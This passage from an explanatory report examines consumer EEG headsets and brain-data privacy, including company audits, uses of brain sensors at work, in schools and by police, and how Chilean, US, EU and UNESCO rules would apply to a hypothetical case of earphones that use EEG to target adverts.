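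Researchers are also starting to build the components that a persuasive chatbot would need. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (2025) describes NeuroChat, a tutor that uses EEG to estimate how engaged a student is and adjusts the difficulty and pace of its explanations. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) presents a system that matches EEG readings to individual words in a spoken conversation. In that paper, "agreement" means that the AI behaved as the person expected, not that the person accepted its argument. For example, someone can expect a chatbot to praise a politician they dislike.

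Even a working agreement decoder might add little. Suppose a chatbot can choose between two arguments, and one would move Anna's opinion 4 points further than the other. Choosing at random would gain 2 of those points on average. If an EEG headset identified the better argument 60 per cent of the time, the average gain would be 2.4 points, only 0.4 more than chance. The chatbot could get the same benefit by asking Anna what she thought of its last argument, if she answered honestly.

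The headset has a clearer advantage over asking listeners directly when the questions would reveal their purpose. Kondoh hopes to combine EEG earphones with streaming and wellness apps to support people's moods on commutes or before sleep. The company running such an app could choose which mood the loop aims for. It might choose calm because the listener asked for it, or whatever mood keeps people subscribed. The listener could not tell from the music which goal the company had chosen.

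## What audits and case reports show about devices in use

Companies sell headbands and headphones that record EEG. Researchers and reporters have checked what some of these companies promise to do with the recordings, and have documented employers, schools and police using similar devices.

### The 2024 audit

*Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) examined 30 companies for the Neurorights Foundation, a group chaired by Yuste that campaigns for legal protection of the brain. The companies sell products that anyone can buy online and that collect neural data, meaning information obtained by measuring the nervous system. The report left out medical devices, products sold only to businesses, and devices that stimulate the brain without measuring it. Twenty-seven of the companies sell EEG devices, at prices from $30 to $25,000.

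The researchers gathered each company's privacy policy, terms of service and licence agreements, and wrote to the company up to three times to ask for anything they had missed. Eleven companies replied. Two researchers separately answered a fixed list of questions about each company's documents, and a third settled any disagreements.

They concluded that 29 of the 30 companies appeared to have access to customers' neural data, with no meaningful limits. The table shows their other findings.

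| Question | Companies whose documents state or imply yes | State no | Don't mention it or are unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company share data with third parties? | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Does it sell data? | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Can data pass to a new owner in a merger or sale? | 12 | 0 | 18 |
| Can customers withdraw consent? | 16 | 0 | 14 |
| Can customers have data deleted? | 14 | 0 | 16 |

The audit's most alarming figures include companies that simply did not rule a practice out. Genser and colleagues report that 29 companies "can and may" transfer data to third parties, but only 20 said so explicitly and the other nine were unclear. They also report that over 85 per cent of companies could apparently sell data, although only two implied that they do. This is a fair warning to buyers, who have no promise to rely on, but it is not evidence that 26 companies sell brain recordings. Retellings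 can drop this caution. Crawford's 2026 article on the Chinese site Huxiu, for example, says that two companies have already sold brain data directly.

Only 13 companies mentioned neural data, so customers of the others could not tell whether a promise about "personal information" covered their EEG. OpenBCI, for example, told customers that it could disclose non-identifying information "without restriction". If a company treats an EEG recording with no name attached as non-identifying, its promises about personal data do not protect the recording.

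### Consent through terms of service

Customers usually consent by accepting a company's terms. At eight of the 30 companies, buyers could not read a privacy policy covering the device before paying. Only ten committed to meaningfully notifying customers if their practices changed, so a person could agree to one set of terms and later be subject to another without knowing it.

Withdrawing consent can also mean losing the use of a device. Neeuro told customers who wished to withdraw to write to the company and immediately stop using its products, including a $429 headband. Several companies offered withdrawal or deletion only to people whose local law requires it, such as residents of the European Union. Even after a deletion request, many kept the data with names and other direct identifiers removed.

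Some companies asked for more specific consent. Muse, a headband for sleep and meditation, invited customers to join a research programme in which they agreed to share de-identified EEG with outside researchers. By contrast, Myndlift reserved the right to give academic researchers its customers' EEG, cognitive test results and details such as age, gender and health, after removing names and contact information.

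People who stay with a company for years also face the risk that it will be sold. Genser and colleagues compared brain data with the genetic data held by 23andMe, a DNA-testing company that went bankrupt in 2025 and sold its customers' data along with the rest of the business. Customers who had chosen 23andMe years earlier had no say in who bought it.

### The 2026 investigation

In November 2026, the magazine *Science* published a year-long investigation that covered 57 companies. Bradbury (2026), in *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*, reports its main findings, which can be compared with the earlier audit:

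| Finding | 2024 audit, 30 companies | 2026 investigation, 57 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Company states that it will not sell the data | 13% | 11% |
| No privacy policy covering the device | 27% | 26% |
| Policy allows transfer to a new owner | 40% | More than two-thirds |

The companies and the questions differed, so the table cannot establish a trend, but it gives no sign that policies had become more protective.

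The investigation also found that Interaxon, the Canadian company that makes Muse, had removed names and email addresses from about 50,000 hours of customers' recordings and used them to train an AI model without explicitly telling the customers. When *Science* asked about this, the company's marketing chief agreed that users should be explicitly informed, and Interaxon added the training to its privacy policy. The change did little for people whose recordings had already been used, because removing their influence from the model would be extremely difficult.

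An auditor who read Muse's old policy would not have learned that the company was training AI on the recordings. An auditor would need to inspect a company's servers and contracts to find out whether it breaks a strict policy or ever uses the rights it reserves in a loose one.

Companies now hold tens of millions of hours of EEG recordings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*. The companies' own figures need checking. Flowtime, which makes a meditation headband, claimed 1.5 million hours over about 72,000 sessions, or about 21 hours per session, so it probably meant minutes.

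Developers want these recordings to train brain foundation models. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) explains that a developer hides short stretches of many recordings and trains a model to fill them in. The model learns what brain activity usually looks like, without anyone labelling the recordings. A developer can then adapt the model to a particular task with few examples. One such model, BrainWave, needed only five examples to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease.

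This makes it hard to ask for informed consent. A customer who records her sleep in 2026 cannot know which conditions, moods or preferences a developer will later be able to look for in the recording. If the company kept only a nightly sleep score, it would have much less data to reinterpret.

Regulators have done little so far. Chile's Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete one user's brain data in 2023. ZME Science reported that three US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2025 to investigate how neurotechnology companies handle brain data. As of early December 2026, the FTC appears to have published no action over brain data from a consumer headset. DWT's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), a law firm briefing, notes that the law the FTC enforces does not require companies to post privacy policies. A company that posts no policy therefore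 has no written privacy promises that it could break.

The Neurorights Foundation is preparing an annual scorecard for the industry. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, counted 271 neurotechnology companies and found that the market has been shifting towards consumer products since 2018.

### What the devices claim to detect

Most consumer devices record voltages from a few electrodes, and their software turns these into a score for focus, stress, relaxation or sleep. In October 2026, Neurable launched the Neurable One, headphones with 12 EEG sensors. *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift* (White, 2026) describes how they give the wearer feedback on focus and fatigue. *Neurable launches its newest brain-scanning headphones* (Cooper, 2026) describes them as a product for work, rest and play, so a person might wear them for much of the day.

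Some companies claim to detect feelings. BrainBit's headband offers a "social competition" in which a group can compare how happy people in the room are. MyndPlay sells games and films that users influence with "their mind and emotions".

Genser and colleagues did not test whether any of the 30 products worked. They cite a review by the ethicists Anna Wexler and Peter Reiner, who found "little evidence" that consumer EEG devices alter mental states and behaviour as advertised. Another review, from 2019, found that companies' broad claims about wearable brain devices were largely unsubstantiated. Both reviews predate the newest devices. Searches turned up no published independent test of the Neurable One's scores.

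A convincing test of a focus score would compare it with another measure of lapses in attention, such as missed signals in a long, dull task. The score would also have to predict those lapses better than a program given only the time of day and how long the person had been working, since people tend to get tired as the day goes on.

Raw EEG kept by a company can expose people even if the score computed from it is weak. In *BrainCo*, a 2025 investigation by Hunterbrook Media, the law professor Nita Farahany argued that newer AI could extract more from old recordings, including parts once dismissed as noise. A former executive of BrainCo, which makes EEG headbands, called the idea of picking up meaningful brain waves with such sensors "pseudoscience-y". Judging by the experiments described earlier, consumer EEG probably carries some information about a person's state, but newer AI cannot recover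 what the electrodes never picked up.

### Workers

Reporters and researchers have described employers, schools and police using brain sensors, but these cases cannot show how common the practice is. Journalists look for disturbing examples, and an employer that uses a headset without trouble is unlikely to make the news.

Employers use brain sensors mostly to monitor fatigue. According to Genser and colleagues, companies in transport and manufacturing already use SmartCap's Lifeband, which records EEG to detect microsleeps lasting only seconds. A Scientific American article reports that train drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai line wear brain sensors throughout the working day. It is unclear whether these drivers can refuse or who keeps the recordings.

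Monitoring drivers for drowsiness is easier to justify than most uses of these devices, because a driver who falls asleep could kill hundreds of people. But an alarm in the cab would alert the driver without sending anything to a manager. Genser and colleagues warn that employers could also use such data to discipline or dismiss people, though they present this as a possibility, not a documented case.

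Soldiers have even less freedom to refuse. Sternstein (2026), in *AI-powered military neurotech*, reports that some scientists worry that AI's ability to monitor a soldier's mental state may outpace the ability to protect the data from misuse.

### Pupils

In the best-documented school case, an investor in BrainCo gave 50 of the company's headbands to a primary school in Jindong, in eastern China, which reportedly used them to monitor pupils' concentration. According to Genser and colleagues, the full data went to the teacher and the company's server, but not to parents. BrainCo replied that the headbands trained concentration and did not monitor it. The programme was suspended in 2019 after a *Wall Street Journal* video about it drew more than a million views.

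Hunterbrook Media reports that four years later BrainCo won a contract to supply headbands to schoolchildren in Ningxia, a region with a large Muslim minority. Hunterbrook has an affiliate that invests in companies it reports on, but it declared no position related to this article.

BrainCo has given conflicting accounts of what it stores. In 2019 its founder told an interviewer that the company had EEG data from more than 50,000 people, including over 6,000 students in Latin America. In 2025 a spokesperson told Hunterbrook that all EEG stays on the user's own device and that the app deletes it after each use. Three days later, BrainCo revised the policy for its FocusCalm headband, and the policy now includes the same promise. But an older policy for all its devices, still on another BrainCo website, listed raw EEG among the data the company collects. A sports doctor who trains athletes with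 the headbands also said that sessions are saved in the cloud.

Some of Hunterbrook's evidence is weaker than the rest. Instructions for software developers show that the headband sends brain data to an app every half second, but an app could delete the data without uploading it. The former executive also doubted that the company had collected much. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without access to the company's servers.

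Even if BrainCo followed the revised policy exactly, it would still receive the scores calculated from the EEG. A teacher who wants to know which children are daydreaming needs only those scores, so deleting the raw recording protects a child from future decoders but not from the judgement the school is already making.

### Party members and suspects

Hunterbrook also reports, citing an American defence think tank, that a Chinese government-run institute announced a system in 2022 that combined EEG with facial recognition to assess how committed Communist Party members were to the party. The institute removed the announcement after an outcry. The announcement is not evidence that anyone used the system, and none of the decoding experiments described earlier measured a lasting political attitude. If officials did trust such scores, though, they could harm the careers of loyal members who were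 scored wrongly, as well as expose dissenters.

The iCognative system looks for the EEG response to details a suspect recognises. Crawford reports that police in Dubai used it to press suspects into confessing. Such a confession does not show that the test works, because a suspect who believes the machine has exposed him may confess whether or not it has, and an innocent person might give in too. It is unclear whether suspects in Dubai can refuse the test.

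The use of brain tests that Chandler describes has influenced criminal judgments in India. In 2008, a court in Pune convicted a woman of murdering her former fiancé, relying partly on an EEG test. She had agreed to sit silently with electrodes on her head while listening to statements about the crime. In 2010, India's Supreme Court ruled that investigators may not force anyone to take such a test. Suspects in custody may still reasonably fear that refusing will make them look guilty.

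### Advertising

Emotiv and BrainAccess market their EEG equipment for neuromarketing, which uses brain measurements to study how people respond to products and advertisements. Participants normally know that they are wearing a headset and can decline or leave, but they may not know how long the company will keep the recordings.

Companies could also use EEG from headbands sold for sleep or meditation to target advertisements at the people who wear them. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?*, ethicists worry that wearables could give technology companies precise data about people's reactions to online content. Searches found no documented case of a company using headband EEG to target advertisements. Some companies in the 2024 audit reserved the right to share personal information with affiliates for marketing, but did not make clear whether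 that included EEG.

### When refusing gives something away

A voluntary programme can put pressure on people even if nobody punishes them for refusing. Suppose a railway offers a fatigue headset to 100 drivers, 20 of whom are often tired. Ten of the tired drivers refuse because they fear what it would show, and 8 of the 80 alert drivers refuse on principle. Then 10 of the 18 who refuse (56 per cent) are often tired, compared with 20 per cent of all drivers. A manager who knows only who refused could reasonably suspect them of being tired, and the 8 alert drivers would have to wear the headset to remove that suspicion.

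The railway could avoid this by keeping managers from seeing who refused or what the headsets recorded. An independent clinic could run the programme and give each driver's results only to that driver. These protections matter more than the wording of a consent form, because drivers' freedom to refuse depends on what their employer can learn from a refusal.

### Tracing a recording back to a person

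Companies often rely on de-identification to justify sharing or reusing recordings. In the 2024 audit, 17 of the 30 companies mentioned it, but none told customers how hard it is to do well with brain data. Bradbury reports that researchers have identified individuals from EEG, and that a 2026 study at the University of South-Eastern Norway found patient-specific information both in recordings and in features calculated from them.

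Identifying the person behind an anonymous recording generally requires either a second recording known to come from the same person or other details that narrow the search. For example, an investigator might compare a named EEG recording from a clinic with a database of 200,000 people, roughly the number of users Muse has reported. If the matching program wrongly pairs two different people once in 1,000 comparisons, it will produce about 200 false matches, and the investigator will not know which match is right. If the database also lists age, sex and town, and only 50 people fit the patient's details, the expected number of false matches falls to 0.05, so a match is probably correct.

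The details stored alongside the EEG can matter as much as the EEG itself. BrainCo's older policy listed location, gender and time stamps among the data it collected. A sleep headband's recordings also show when a person went to bed and woke up, and a few weeks of those times could be enough to identify them if another source, such as a phone, showed the same pattern.

In 2024, Genser and colleagues thought that consumer databases were too small for anyone to identify users from their brain data, but they expected this to change. The databases have since become much larger.

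De-identification also makes it harder for people to withdraw their recordings. A company that cannot tell which recording is Anna's cannot delete it when she asks. If the company can find it, the recording is not anonymous, and anyone who obtains the company's records may be able to find it too.

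## What the law now protects, tested on one case

Anna buys earphones that record EEG and accepts the terms with one tap. Their app plays free music and adverts, and the earphones record her brain's response to each advert. A model turns the recordings into a label, "likes sweet drinks". The earphone company sells the label to a drinks firm and uses her reactions to choose the wording, voice and music of the next advert she hears.

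The company is invented, but earbuds with EEG sensors are already on sale. According to DWT, NextSense launched a pair in February 2026 that plays sounds meant to deepen the wearer's sleep. The invented company records Anna's brain signals, infers what she likes, sells that inference and uses the next advert to influence her. Few laws cover all four steps. The comparison below assumes at first that the company is big enough for every law to apply.

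### Chile

In October 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and psychological integrity. It also requires lawmakers to regulate the use of technology on people, and especially to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it.

Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, soon tested it. He bought an Emotiv headset and accepted the terms, but his free licence did not let him export his recordings, which Emotiv kept in its cloud. Emotiv argued that he had agreed to this and that it could use recordings for research after anonymising them.

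In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. It reasoned that the law requires a person's express consent to research, and that anonymising the recordings does not replace that consent. A company that gathers information for one purpose cannot use it for another unless the person knows and approves. The court also held that the authorities should examine such devices before they go on sale. It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data, and told the health regulator and the customs service to review the headset.

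Anna could go straight to court, as Girardi did, and would have a good chance of getting her recordings deleted. Her one tap would probably not count as consent to the sale. But a Chilean judgment binds only the parties to the case, and in Girardi's case the court imposed no fine and did not consider inferences or adverts. Deleting the company's files would not retrieve a label that the drinks firm had already bought. The constitution leaves the details to ordinary legislation, and a bill to supply them had not passed when the court ruled. Chile's general data-protection law, passed in 2024 and due to take effect on 1 December 2026, creates a regulator that can fine companies.

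### Four American states

Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have each added brain data to an existing privacy law. All four definitions include information generated by measuring the central nervous system, so they cover Anna's EEG. The laws differ mainly in whether the company has to ask her first.

Colorado's law took effect on 7 August 2024, according to Plural's bill summary, *HB 24-1058* (2024). It makes neural data a form of sensitive data under the state's privacy act, so companies need consent to process it. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) does this by adding "biological data" to the list of sensitive data and stating that biological data includes neural data. But it defines biological data as data used or intended for identifying people. Anna's company uses EEG to choose adverts, not to identify her, so it could argue that it needs no consent.

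Hunton's *Colorado Amends Privacy Act with H.B. 1058*, a law firm briefing, takes the opposite view, because the definition of neural data does not mention identification. Hunton's reading is probably the better one, since the bill's opening declaration lists biological data and neural data as two separate additions and describes neural data as always containing information that may link it to a person.

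California does not require consent first. Its law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Bill expanding definition of sensitive personal information to include neural data*. In a memo to the state's privacy regulator, *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, Mahoney (2024) explains that consumers can direct a business to limit its use of sensitive information to what the product needs. They can also see and delete their data and stop its sale. Until Anna uses these rights, the company can record her, label her and sell the label if it has given her notice.

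California is clearer than the other states about the label itself. Ezel, a legal summary site, reports that the state's attorney general has concluded that inferences a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences are personal information. Anna can therefore ask to see the label "likes sweet drinks" and forbid the company to sell it. The right to limit the use of sensitive data has an exception, reproduced by Proteus-Cyber, for data that a business handles without the purpose of inferring characteristics about the person. Anna's company cannot use the exception, because its purpose is to infer what she likes. A company that used her recordings only to train a general model of sleep, much as Interaxon did with Muse recordings, might be able to use it.

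Montana has the most detailed consent rules. Under the Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025), in force since October 2025, a company needs express consent to collect neurotechnology data and separate consent to pass it to a third party, whom it must name. It also needs consent to sell the data or base marketing on it. Police need a warrant or an investigative subpoena to search a consumer database of this data.

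The law has two weaknesses. The legislature added brain data to an act on genetic testing but left the definition of regulated businesses unchanged, so it still covers companies that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. Perkins Coie, another law firm, describes the act's scope in the same way. Anna's earphone company does neither, so it may have no duties under the act. Even if the company is covered, the act's definition of marketing excludes customised offers in a company's own app, so a court might decide that the company could adjust Anna's next advert without the separate consent for marketing.

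Connecticut's law took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers only data from the central nervous system and requires consent before processing, according to *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data*, evidence submitted to Vermont's legislature (Collins, 2026). This is the simplest of the four protections for Anna, because the company must ask her before it records her.

Once she has agreed, the four laws do little to limit how the company steers her. Colorado and Connecticut let people opt out of targeted advertising, but their definitions of it exclude adverts based on a person's activity in the company's own app. The company could need her permission to use her EEG for adverts, but the laws don't limit how it may use those adverts to influence her.

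### Laws passed in 2026

Vermont enacted the broadest statement of rights but attached the fewest duties to it. The Vermont General Assembly's *H.814* (2026), which took effect when the governor signed it in spring 2026, recognises six rights, including mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity. It defines none of its terms, gives companies no instructions and has no enforcement mechanism. A state advisory council must propose definitions by 15 January 2027.

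As introduced, the bill would have prohibited anyone from using a brain-computer interface to bypass a person's conscious decision-making without specific, written consent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* (2026). It would also have let individuals sue, according to Cooley's survey of that year's bills (2026). Neither provision was in the version that passed. The first would have been the closest any of these state laws came to a rule against covert steering, although Anna's earphones might not have counted as a brain-computer interface.

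Vermont also passed a general privacy law, S.71, which the governor signed on 16 June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026) explains that it treats neural data as sensitive, so companies will need consent to process or sell it. People will also be able to see the inferences a company has drawn about them. But the law does not take effect until 1 January 2028, and only the attorney general can enforce it.

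Delaware has gone furthest in restricting data sales. Its governor signed HB 380 on 2 September 2026, according to the Delaware Governor's Office's *Legislative Advisories #57* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act* reports that a company will be able to sell sensitive data, which now includes neural data, only if the sale is strictly necessary for a product the customer asked for and the customer consents. Anna's music does not depend on a drinks firm receiving her EEG recording, so the company could not sell the firm that recording even with her permission.

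The label "likes sweet drinks" may have less protection than the recording. Delaware now counts inferences as sensitive if they reveal a sensitive category, such as a medical condition, so "probably depressed" would be sensitive. "Likes sweet drinks" reveals no such category, so the company could argue that it is ordinary personal data, even though it came from Anna's brain. Anna would still have a right to see the label, because the amended law extends the right of access to all inferences drawn from personal data. But if the company's argument succeeded, the strict limit on sales would not cover the label, and the company could sell it even though it has no right to sell the recording.

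By July 2026, Vermont was the only state that had enacted a neural data law that year, according to Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* (2026). Cooley had counted nine neural data bills in six states in the first six weeks of the year. One of them, Illinois's SB 2994, would extend a genetic privacy act to brain data, as Montana did, but it would apply to companies that sell neurotechnology and let people sue for at least $2,500. California's AB 1883 would stop employers from using surveillance tools that collect neural data. An older California bill on brain-computer interfaces failed on 2 February 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB44* (2025).

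### Companies too small to count

Most of these laws apply only to companies above a certain size, and most consumer headset makers are small. Suppose Anna's company has 200,000 American customers, about as many as Muse has reported in total, and they are spread evenly across the country.

| State | Law applies to a company that | Customers in the state | Applies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Has revenue above about $26.6 million, trades data on 100,000 people, or earns half its revenue from selling data | 23,000 | Only if it meets a revenue test |
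| Colorado | Handles data on 100,000 people, or 25,000 if it earns money from selling data | 3,500 | No |
| Connecticut | Handles any sensitive data | 2,200 | Yes |
| Delaware (from 2027) | Handles data on 10,000 people, or 5,000 if data sales bring in over a fifth of its revenue | 600 | No |
| Vermont, S.71 (from 2028) | Handles data on 35,000 people, or sensitive data on 3,000, or sells data on 3,000 | 400 | No |

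Everyone whose data a company handles counts toward the thresholds, including people who only visit its website, so a company that tracks its visitors heavily could reach the thresholds sooner. Most of the consent rules above would probably still not apply to a company of this size. Delaware's strict limit on sales would apply to Apple or Meta, but not to most of the firms in the 2024 audit.

### Federal law in the United States

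The United States has no general federal privacy law. *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* (Antonopoulos, November 2026) describes the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as dealing with unfair or deceptive practices case by case. If Anna's company had promised not to sell her data, the sale would be deceptive. If the terms disclosed the sale, the FTC would have to show that it was unfair, which requires a substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. It would be hard to show that one advert for a fizzy drink was a substantial injury.

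The Management of Individuals' Neural Data (MIND) Act, *S. 2925* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would not change this directly. Introduced in September 2025, it would order the FTC to spend a year studying neural data and related data that can reveal mental states, and to report on neuromarketing, resale and uses that should be illegal even with consent. It would put no duties on companies, but it would lead to rules for federal agencies that buy neurotechnology. DWT reported in May 2026 that the bill had not advanced and was unlikely to in an election year. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

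Congress could also weaken state privacy laws. The advocacy group EPIC warns that another federal proposal, the SECURE Data Act, would override Delaware's privacy law and stop states from passing stronger ones.

### European data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not mention neural data, but it covers all four things the company does. Anna's recordings and the label are personal data because they relate to an identifiable person. The regulation's definition of profiling includes predicting someone's "personal preferences" and "interests".

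A company needs a legal basis for each use. In a July 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that users of a free social network cannot reasonably expect it to personalise adverts with their data without their consent. The same reasoning would apply at least as strongly to EEG. Consent must be specific, informed and freely given, so one tap to accept all the terms would not cover recording, selling and advertising. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Anna can also object at any time to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop.

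Article 9 sets a stricter rule for special categories of data, which include health, political opinions, religious beliefs and biometric data used to identify someone. The company would need her explicit consent to process such data, unless another exception applied. Whether EEG recordings fall under this rule depends on what they reveal. A recording that shows only a taste for sweet drinks does not, but one that shows signs of epilepsy is health data. The company cannot know in advance which recordings will show such signs, so it would be wise to treat them all as health data.

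If the advert were for a political party, the same reading would reveal a political opinion and Article 9 would apply. The Court of Justice has held that an indirect inference can be enough, even if it is wrong. A company therefore could not avoid Article 9 by pointing out that the decoder it used to infer Anna's politics had a high error rate.

Authorities can fine a company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and Anna can complain to them or sue for compensation. But if she gives valid consent to personalised adverts, the GDPR does little to limit how persuasive they can be, because it regulates the use of her data rather than the adverts' effect on what she wants.

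### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems, so it can apply to a harmful use even when a person has agreed to share her data. It has separate rules on reading emotions and on manipulating people.

The act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. Such data include data on physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and, unlike under the GDPR, need not identify anyone, so EEG very probably qualifies. The preamble gives satisfaction and amusement as examples of emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue.

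Anna's company would have a weak case if it denied reading emotions. "Likes sweet drinks" is a preference, not a passing feeling or an intention to buy, but the model infers it from her momentary pleasure in an advert. If the model also predicted what she was about to buy, it would be inferring an intention.

Since 2 February 2025 the act has prohibited AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer could not give Anna the earphones to find out whether she was bored in meetings. The prohibition does not cover her use of them at home, but the duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating has applied there since 2 August 2026. Such systems also count as high-risk, so their makers will have to manage risks, test accuracy and provide for human oversight. Those requirements were due to apply from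 the same date, but EU institutions have since moved to postpone them to December 2027.

The ban on manipulation, also in force since February 2025, is the nearest thing in any of these laws to a rule against covert steering. Article 5 prohibits an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- It uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
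- Its objective or effect is "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- It causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes "significant harm" to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The company's adverts would probably be legal. Anna hears every word, although she does not know why the app chose them, so a regulator would have to rely on the words "manipulative or deceptive". Under the preamble, ordinary advertising that complies with the law is not in itself harmful manipulation. The preamble also lists machine-brain interfaces as a technology that could make manipulation easier, which would help the regulator's case. But the ban applies only where there is significant harm, and buying a drink is not a significant harm.

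Suppose instead that the app promoted online betting, used Anna's EEG to detect when she felt low, and played the adverts then. If she lost her savings, the harm would be significant. The regulator would still have to show that the technique caused her decision to bet, which is hard when nobody can trace a small rise in sales to particular customers. Internal documents stating the company's aim might be better evidence than any measurement of Anna.

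Article 5 separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but a passing low mood is none of these. A company that breaks the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### International standards

UNESCO's General Conference adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in Samarkand on 11 November 2025 (Debnath, 2026, *From Data Privacy To Mental Privacy*). It is the first global standard on the subject. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, advises against non-medical use by children, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. It also covers marketing, as well as other kinds of data that can be used to infer mental states.

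The text of UNESCO's recommendation covers Anna's case better than any of the statutes, but it is not binding. UNESCO's members had a year to submit it to their national authorities, but none has to pass a law. Anna could cite it in court only as a guide to interpreting other rules.

Other international bodies have followed. LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* describes an October 2026 paper that recommends policies for protecting brain data. In the same month, dpa-AFX's *As Brain Data Could Be Used In Court, UN Calls For Limits* (2026) covered a warning in a UN report that signals from a gaming headset could one day be used in court as evidence against the person who wore it. Most of the laws above concern companies and would do little to stop that, though Montana's warrant rule is an exception.

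### The same case without a brain recording

Suppose instead that the earphones have no EEG sensors, and the company infers from Anna's heart rate, or from her conversations with the app's chatbot, that she likes sweet drinks. It sells the same label and plays the same adverts.

| Protection | EEG | Heart rate | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's clause on brain activity | Yes | No | No |
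| Consent before processing neural data (Colorado, Connecticut) | Yes, though Colorado's wording is open to dispute | No | No |
| California's right to limit the use of neural data | Yes | No | No |
| California's right to see the label and stop its sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GDPR consent for personalised adverts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act notice of emotion recognition | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Act ban on harmful manipulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

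In the United States, Anna loses nearly every protection specific to the case, although the company knows the same thing about her. Montana's act expressly excludes the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity, such as breathing rate and pupil dilation, and California excludes anything inferred from information that is not neural. Colorado's wider category of biological data includes bodily functions, but only when a company uses the data to identify people. Washington State's health privacy law, which covers vital signs and lets people sue, might help, but only if the heart rate reveals something about Anna's health.

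California's lawmakers made the exclusion because "all human behavior is ultimately the result of nervous system activity", according to the legislature's analysis, which Mahoney quotes. A law that covered everything behaviour reveals about the mind would cover every purchase and every click.

Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, accepts that neural data need protection but argues that this is far from sufficient, because companies can learn so much about mental activity from other data. He also criticises definitions limited to the central nervous system, such as Connecticut's. Such definitions may leave out wristbands that read the nerve signals controlling the hand. Some 2026 state bills would have included information derived from behaviour, according to Morrison Foerster, but the laws that passed in Vermont and Delaware added neural data as a separate category.

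The outcome under European law changes less because that law depends less on the sensor. Heart rate is a physiological characteristic, so the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition still apply. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, the workplace ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text, because text is not biometric data. An employer would therefore break the ban by inferring boredom from staff's faces, but not from their messages.

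The chat version may also influence Anna the most, since the largest measured shifts in opinion came from chatbots without brain data. The laws written for neural data therefore don't cover the method of influence with the best evidence that it works.

They also don't cover adverts tuned on a simulated brain, which require no recording of Anna. Only general rules on manipulation and unfair trading would apply to these adverts.

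### The laws compared

The table gives each law's position in early December 2026. "Steering" means adjusting adverts in response to the person's reactions.

| Law | Trigger | Consent rule | Cover for inferences | Cover for steering | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile: constitution and Emotiv ruling | Brain activity and information from it | Express consent for research use | Not decided | Not decided | Individuals can go to court |
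| Colorado | Central or peripheral nervous system data | Before processing | Unclear | None beyond consent | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| California | The same, unless inferred from non-neural data | None; right to limit use and stop sale | Yes, as personal information | None beyond those rights | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| Montana | The same, without physical effects such as breathing | Express, and separate for sharing | Unclear | Exempts offers in a company's own app | Attorney general; may not reach headset makers |
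| Connecticut | Central nervous system data | Before processing | Unclear | None beyond consent | Attorney general |
| Vermont H.814 | Undefined | None | Undefined | A right, with no duties attached | None |
| Vermont S.71 (from 2028) | Neural data | Before processing | Right to see them | None beyond consent | Attorney general |
| Delaware HB 380 (from 2027) | Neural data | Before processing; sale only if strictly necessary | Right to see them; stricter rules if they reveal a sensitive category | None beyond consent | Attorney general |
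| US FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive practice | None | Only if unfair or deceptive | Only if unfair or deceptive | FTC, case by case |
| MIND Act (proposed) | Neural and related data | None; orders a study | To be studied | To be studied | None against companies |
| GDPR | Any personal data | Needed in practice for these adverts; explicit for special categories | Yes | Right to object to marketing profiles | Regulators, and individuals in court |
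| EU AI Act | Emotion recognition from biometric data; manipulation by any AI system | Notice, not consent; banned at work and school | Emotions and intentions | Yes, if significant harm is likely | National authorities |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Neural data and other data that reveal mental states | Explicit consent advised | Yes, as advice | Yes, as advice | None |

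## The argument over neurorights

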